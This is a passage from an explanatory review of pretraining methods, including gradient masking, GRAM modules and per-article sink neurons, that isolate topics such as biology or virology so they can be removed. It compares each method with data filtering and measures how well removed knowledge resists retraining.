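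The group also applied gradient routing to a mixture of experts, in a game where an agent moves around a five-by-five grid towards a diamond or a ghost. When the experimenters could see which target the agent had reached, they updated only the matching expert and trained the gate to choose it. Otherwise they updated everything. With labels available for 5% of the squares, the diamond expert did about as well as other methods given six times as many labels. A gate can therefore learn to divide work between experts in a way that someone has chosen, though two targets on a small grid are much easier to separate than the subjects in a language model's training text.

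### Removing biology from a Wikipedia model

Selective Gradient Masking, the version that Shilov and colleagues developed, assigns a few attention heads and feed-forward units in every block to the target topic. It treats three kinds of text differently:

| Text | Making the prediction | Learning from the error |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as the target topic | The whole model takes part | Only the assigned parameters change |
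| Labelled as general | The assigned parameters are set to zero | Only the other parameters change |
| Unlabelled | The whole model takes part | All parameters can change |

The second row gives the model practice at working without the assigned parameters, which should reduce the damage when someone ablates them.

The first row depends on where the mask acts. Take two consecutive weights, with h = w₁x and y = w₂h, and let e be the rate at which the loss changes with y. The gradient is e·h for w₂ and e·w₂·x for w₁. Cloud and colleagues masked the gradient of activations such as h. This stops w₁ from changing, but w₂ still changes, so text on the target topic can still alter a shared weight. It also blocks the gradient that earlier parameters would receive through h. Selective Gradient Masking calculates all the gradients normally and then discards those for the protected weights. Both w₁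 and w₂ stay the same, while the assigned parameters in earlier layers still receive the correct gradient.

In the main experiment, the group trained a model with 254 million parameters on 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia, of which biology made up 3.7%. In each block, they assigned one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 feed-forward units to biology. They compared this method with two data filters. The weak filter removed the articles labelled as biology, and the strict one also removed those on medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment.

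The next table gives the compute penalty, which is how much less compute an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss. A penalty of 38% means the unfiltered model reaches that loss with 62% of its full training compute.

| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry and environment | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | About 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | About 95% | 67% | −15% |
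| Selective Gradient Masking | 99% | 38% | 6% |

The filters have negative penalties on general knowledge because the compute they saved was used to train the models on more general text. Masking had a 6% penalty there, which seems modest. Its penalty on neighbouring subjects was larger, at 38%, far above the weak filter's 7%. Shilov and colleagues prefer to compare the methods at equal loss on the neighbouring subjects, and by that comparison masking removed more biology knowledge than either filter. A developer who mainly wanted to keep the model good at medicine might still choose the weak filter.

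To test whether the biology knowledge was really gone, the group trained each model on a mixture of biology and other text until its biology loss matched that of the unfiltered model. The masked model and the strictly filtered model each needed 92 million biology tokens, and the weakly filtered model needed 85 million. A model treated with RMU, which scrambles a finished model's internal vectors for a topic, needed only 13 million. The original training data contained about 137 million biology tokens, so the masked model needed about two thirds of that amount.

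Some of this resistance might come from the model being weaker overall. When Shilov and colleagues started instead from filtered models that were equally weak on general knowledge, the masked model took about as many steps to recover as the weakly filtered one. The masked model's biology loss fell faster at first, so some of the knowledge was probably easier to recover than the rest.

The model also learned biology poorly with the assigned parameters. Its penalty on biology was already 85% before ablation, so ablation had little left to remove. A looser version, which had more assigned units and let biology text update some shared parameters, had a penalty of 30% before ablation and 88% after. Stronger isolation thus made learning less efficient, which is the trade-off between interference and transfer that French and Hiratani found.

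### Measuring leakage

A separate experiment measured how much unlabelled text on the target topic teaches the rest of the model. Shilov and colleagues trained models on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the topic to remove. They also trained ordinary models on all the English stories and varying amounts of Spanish, which told them how much Spanish text produces a given loss. Leakage is then:

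leakage = Spanish tokens an ordinary model needs to reach the same loss / unlabelled Spanish tokens in the masked model's training

The masked model was trained with 144 million Spanish tokens unlabelled, a fifth of the total. After ablation, it did only as well at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, so its leakage was about 0.007. Filtering has a leakage of 1 under the same definition, because a filtered model learns normally from every token the filter misses.

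Leakage fell as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters. In the largest model, it stayed between 0.005 and 0.02 when at most 40% of the Spanish was unlabelled. This is encouraging, but the measurement probably overstates how well the method works, because ablation can give the relevant words extremely low probabilities and so raise the loss without removing much knowledge. Shilov and colleagues corrected for this in their other tests but left the correction out here to keep the comparison simple. Spanish and English also differ in most of their words, which should make them easier to separate than biology and medicine.

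### Removable modules around a shared core

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended the idea to several topics at once. Their purpose was to let a developer offer knowledge with dangerous uses to some customers and withhold it from others without training a separate model for each. They call the method gradient-routed auxiliary modules, or GRAM. It adds small feed-forward modules to the ordinary feed-forward layer, the core, in each block. With four topics, the layer computes:

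output = core(h) + m₁A₁(h) + m₂A₂(h) + m₃A₃(h) + m₄A₄(h)

Here h is the layer's input, Aᵢ is the module for topic i, and mᵢ is 1 if that module is on and 0 if it is off. The text's label sets each mᵢ during training and the developer sets it afterwards, so there is no learned router.

Text from one of the topics runs through the core and that topic's module. It always updates the module, and it updates the core with a probability that the developer chooses. General text runs through the core, sometimes together with a randomly chosen module, and updates every part it runs through.

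Roland and colleagues report results as a compute ratio. They train an ordinary model of the same kind on all the data and fit a curve to its loss over training. For any other model, they use the curve to find how many steps the ordinary model needed to reach that model's final loss, then divide by the number of steps the curve gives for the ordinary model's own final loss. If the ordinary model trained for 20,000 steps and matched the other model's final virology loss at step 12,000, the ratio is 0.6.

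This puts topics of different difficulty on a common scale, but a ratio of 0.6 doesn't mean that 40% of the knowledge has gone, because loss falls slowly late in training. If loss fell in inverse proportion to the tenth root of the number of steps, for example, a ratio of 0.6 would correspond to a loss only about 5% above the ordinary model's.

In the first test, the group trained a model with 26 million parameters on two million children's stories covering 48 topics. Four topics, including alien encounters and bygone eras, had their own modules. The table shows compute ratios averaged over versions of the model that kept one of these four topics or none. For the last column, the group briefly retrained each version on the removed topics.

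| Method | General stories | Retained topic | Removed topics | Removed topics after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Separately filtered models | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Low-rank adapters on a frozen core | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| MaxEnt (post-hoc unlearning) | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| DEMix | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.30 |

One GRAM model came very close to matching five separately filtered models. Even the filtered models scored 0.78 on topics removed from their training data, because a story about aliens uses mostly the same language as any other story. A much lower score may therefore indicate general damage, as it clearly does for DEMix. DEMix has no shared core, so each of its experts had to learn basic language from its own small share of the data.

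### What the core and the modules learn from each other

Two settings control the interference between core and modules. The first is how often a topic's text may update the core. When topic text never updated the core, the ratios were 0.90 on general stories, 0.88 on retained topics and 0.69 on removed ones. When it always did, they rose to 0.97, 1.04 and 0.89, so the model improved on the removed topics as well as on the material it was supposed to know.

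The second setting is how often general text runs through a random module during training. If it never did, the model scored 0.98 on general stories with every module off, but only 0.87 with one module on. A change confined to the module's own parameters had made the model worse at unrelated stories, because the module was active for those stories too, so the group had to train the model explicitly to avoid this side effect. When between 40% and 80% of general batches included a module, both scores were about 0.93. When all of them did, the core came to depend on the modules and scored 0.79 without them.

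The main experiment used a model with 800 million parameters, 16 billion tokens of general text, and about 40 million tokens each on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Text from these four topics also updated the model's general weights half the time, although the simple description in Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* has those weights frozen while the model learns from such text. Parameter locality therefore held only in part. Virology text changed the general weights as well as the virology module, and the changes to the general weights remained after the module was removed.

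GRAM still matched the filtered models closely on general, retained and removed text, using a fifth of the total training compute. This may be because the active module absorbed much of what the core would otherwise have learned. MaxEnt removed knowledge of the topics at first, but retraining on half a million tokens per topic, only about 1.3% of the text on each, mostly restored it. Roland and colleagues expect that an attacker with more data could partly restore the knowledge even in a filtered model.

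Low-rank adapters did about as well as GRAM in this test. The group first trained a core on general text alone, froze it, and then trained an adapter for each topic. The special text never changed the core, so parameter locality was complete. Training the modules and the core together had no clear benefit when labels were accurate and there was little special text. In a smaller experiment, replacing GRAM's modules with adapters also made little difference, so the shape of the compartment seems to matter less than how it is trained.

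Each of a GRAM model's four modules can be on or off, which gives 16 possible versions. Roland and colleagues found that the modules combine more reliably than adapters, but they do not yet know why. With all four modules on, GRAM's virology score was the same as with the virology module alone, even though the model had never trained that way. Adding up several adapters made the adapter model worse in every category. When Roland and colleagues raised the strength of a single module from zero to one, the score on its topic rose steadily and the score on general text stayed flat.

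Another experiment on the children's stories tested whether the method could handle more modules by raising the number from 4 to 20. The scores on general stories and retained topics stayed at around 0.9. The score on removed topics rose from about 0.65 to 0.74, perhaps because each module had less text to learn its topic from.

### Larger models and missing labels

Roland and colleagues trained models with between 50 million and 5 billion parameters. GRAM performed similarly to filtering at every size, and the larger the model, the further its score on removed topics fell below that of the ordinary model. A larger model gains more from specialised text, so it also loses more when that knowledge is missing. Roland and colleagues point out in a blog post about the work that this is a relative measure. In absolute terms, larger models were still better at the removed topics than smaller ones.

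The largest model is also hard to compare with the others. The two largest sizes were each trained only once, and the 5-billion-parameter run combined gradients in a new way that kept general text from contributing to each module's updates. In a test on a 200-million-parameter model, this change alone raised GRAM's score on retained topics from 0.75 to 1.11 and left its score on removed topics at about 0.7. Details of how the software routes gradients to modules can therefore matter as much as the design itself.

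The strongest evidence for GRAM comes from a test in which Roland and colleagues removed the labels from half the training data of a 400-million-parameter model. Filtering and adapters treated the unlabelled text as general, while GRAM trained the core and all the modules on it. After ablation, GRAM's ratio on the removed topics was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for both filtering and adapters. On general text, GRAM scored 0.96, compared with 0.99 for filtering.

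That is a large difference, and absorption is the most likely explanation, though the group did not test the mechanism directly. To get good results, they had to shrink the modules to 1.25% of the ordinary layer's width instead of about 10%. They also removed the labels at random. A real classifier would probably miss unusual texts, such as a virology discussion in slang, more often, and a module trained on typical papers may not absorb those as well.

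### A separate mask for each article

Four modules are far too few for a developer who may have to remove any one of millions of documents. In *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026) give each source of text its own combination of neurons from a common pool. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model on Wikipedia, treating each of the roughly six million articles as a source. Each feed-forward layer has 500 shared neurons, which are always active, and 8,000 "sink" neurons. The article's title seeds a random number generator, which picks the 100 sinks that are active when the model reads that article.

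Two articles share on average 100 × 100/8,000 = 1.25 of their 100 sinks per layer, and the chance that they share none in a given layer is about 28%. Gate overlap is therefore low but rarely zero across the whole model. Unlike a learned router, the generator does not use an article's content, so similar articles overlap no more than unrelated ones.

Ghosal and colleagues let every article update the shared neurons and rely on competition to keep an article's particular facts in its own sinks. Updates from other articles soon disturb what the shared neurons learn from any one article. The article's sinks receive the same signal with much less disturbance, so they learn its particular facts first. This leaves little error for the shared neurons to learn from, and any trace of the facts in them tends to fade unless other articles reinforce it.

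To remove an article, the group runs the model with the sinks of the most similar other article instead. On fill-in-the-blank questions, the model could then no longer easily recall most facts that appeared only in the removed article, but it still recalled facts that also appeared elsewhere. It could still guess some facts from the removed article, but so could a model trained without that article. Two post-hoc removal methods damaged facts in similar articles about as fast as they removed the target article.

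Of these experiments, this one comes closest to protecting Holm from a change to Berg, because its controls are facts on related subjects. But the replacement sinks may contribute to the result. If the removed article and its nearest neighbour contain the same fact, the neighbour's sinks can supply it, so the fact's survival doesn't prove that the shared neurons had stored it.

The method also depends on a reading rule, as do the codebooks and side memories that other editors use. In the tests with an article switched on, the experimenters specified which sinks the model should use. Someone who asks where Berg works will not usually name the source, so another component would have to find it.

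In their experiments, Ghosal and colleagues only switch articles off, which leaves the contents in the weights. They note that a developer could delete an article's contents permanently by setting its sinks to zero, but each sink is shared by about 75,000 articles. After 55 such deletions, half the sinks in the pool would be zero, and after 1,000 almost all of them would be.

The design also worked for larger sources. In another model, the seven Harry Potter books shared one set of sinks. With those sinks switched off, the model relearned the books about as slowly as a model that had never seen them. A few steps of training were enough to undo the effect of a post-hoc method. The design averaged 56.0% on four general benchmarks, compared with 55.5% for a standard transformer.

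### Planned removals and unplanned corrections

All of these experiments remove something that a developer marked out before training, whereas factual editors change an arbitrary fact afterwards. If a GRAM model had a module for the shipping industry, deleting it would remove the model's knowledge of Berg's old job at Norvik Shipping, but also of Holm's current one. Training the module on Berg's new job might keep the change out of the core, but it could still affect what the model says about Holm, as could also happen if facts about both people shared an expert.

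Giving each article its own sinks would allow finer control, but each set would still cover a whole document. Switching off the sinks for Berg's article to remove her employer would also remove her birthplace. The employer might still remain, because Norvik's own article could mention her and the method is designed to keep facts that several sources share. A developer could try to retrain Berg's sinks on a corrected article, but none of these groups tested this kind of correction. Ghosal and colleagues describe requests that match no predefined source as an open problem.

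Some abilities may be impossible to separate. Cloud and colleagues give the example of biological weapons, which require much of the same knowledge as ordinary biology. Removing one ability might unavoidably harm the other, however carefully a developer assigned the data. The masked Wikipedia model's losses in medicine and chemistry may be a mild case of this.

It is also unclear whether the separation would survive post-training, in which developers teach a finished language model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Ordinary post-training updates shared weights while all the modules are active, so it could copy knowledge out of a module or make the core depend on that module. Roland and colleagues leave this question to future work, as do Ghosal and colleagues. No one has shown that the methods work at the scale of the largest commercial models, either. Anthropic, which collaborated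 on GRAM, has not used it in any production model and is not sure it ever will.

Most of the evidence is average next-token prediction loss, which can hide a few wrong answers, as average accuracy can in the benchmarks of gated dendrites. The fill-in-the-blank questions are more revealing, but the main comparison tested only 200 facts of each kind on a model trained on six million articles.
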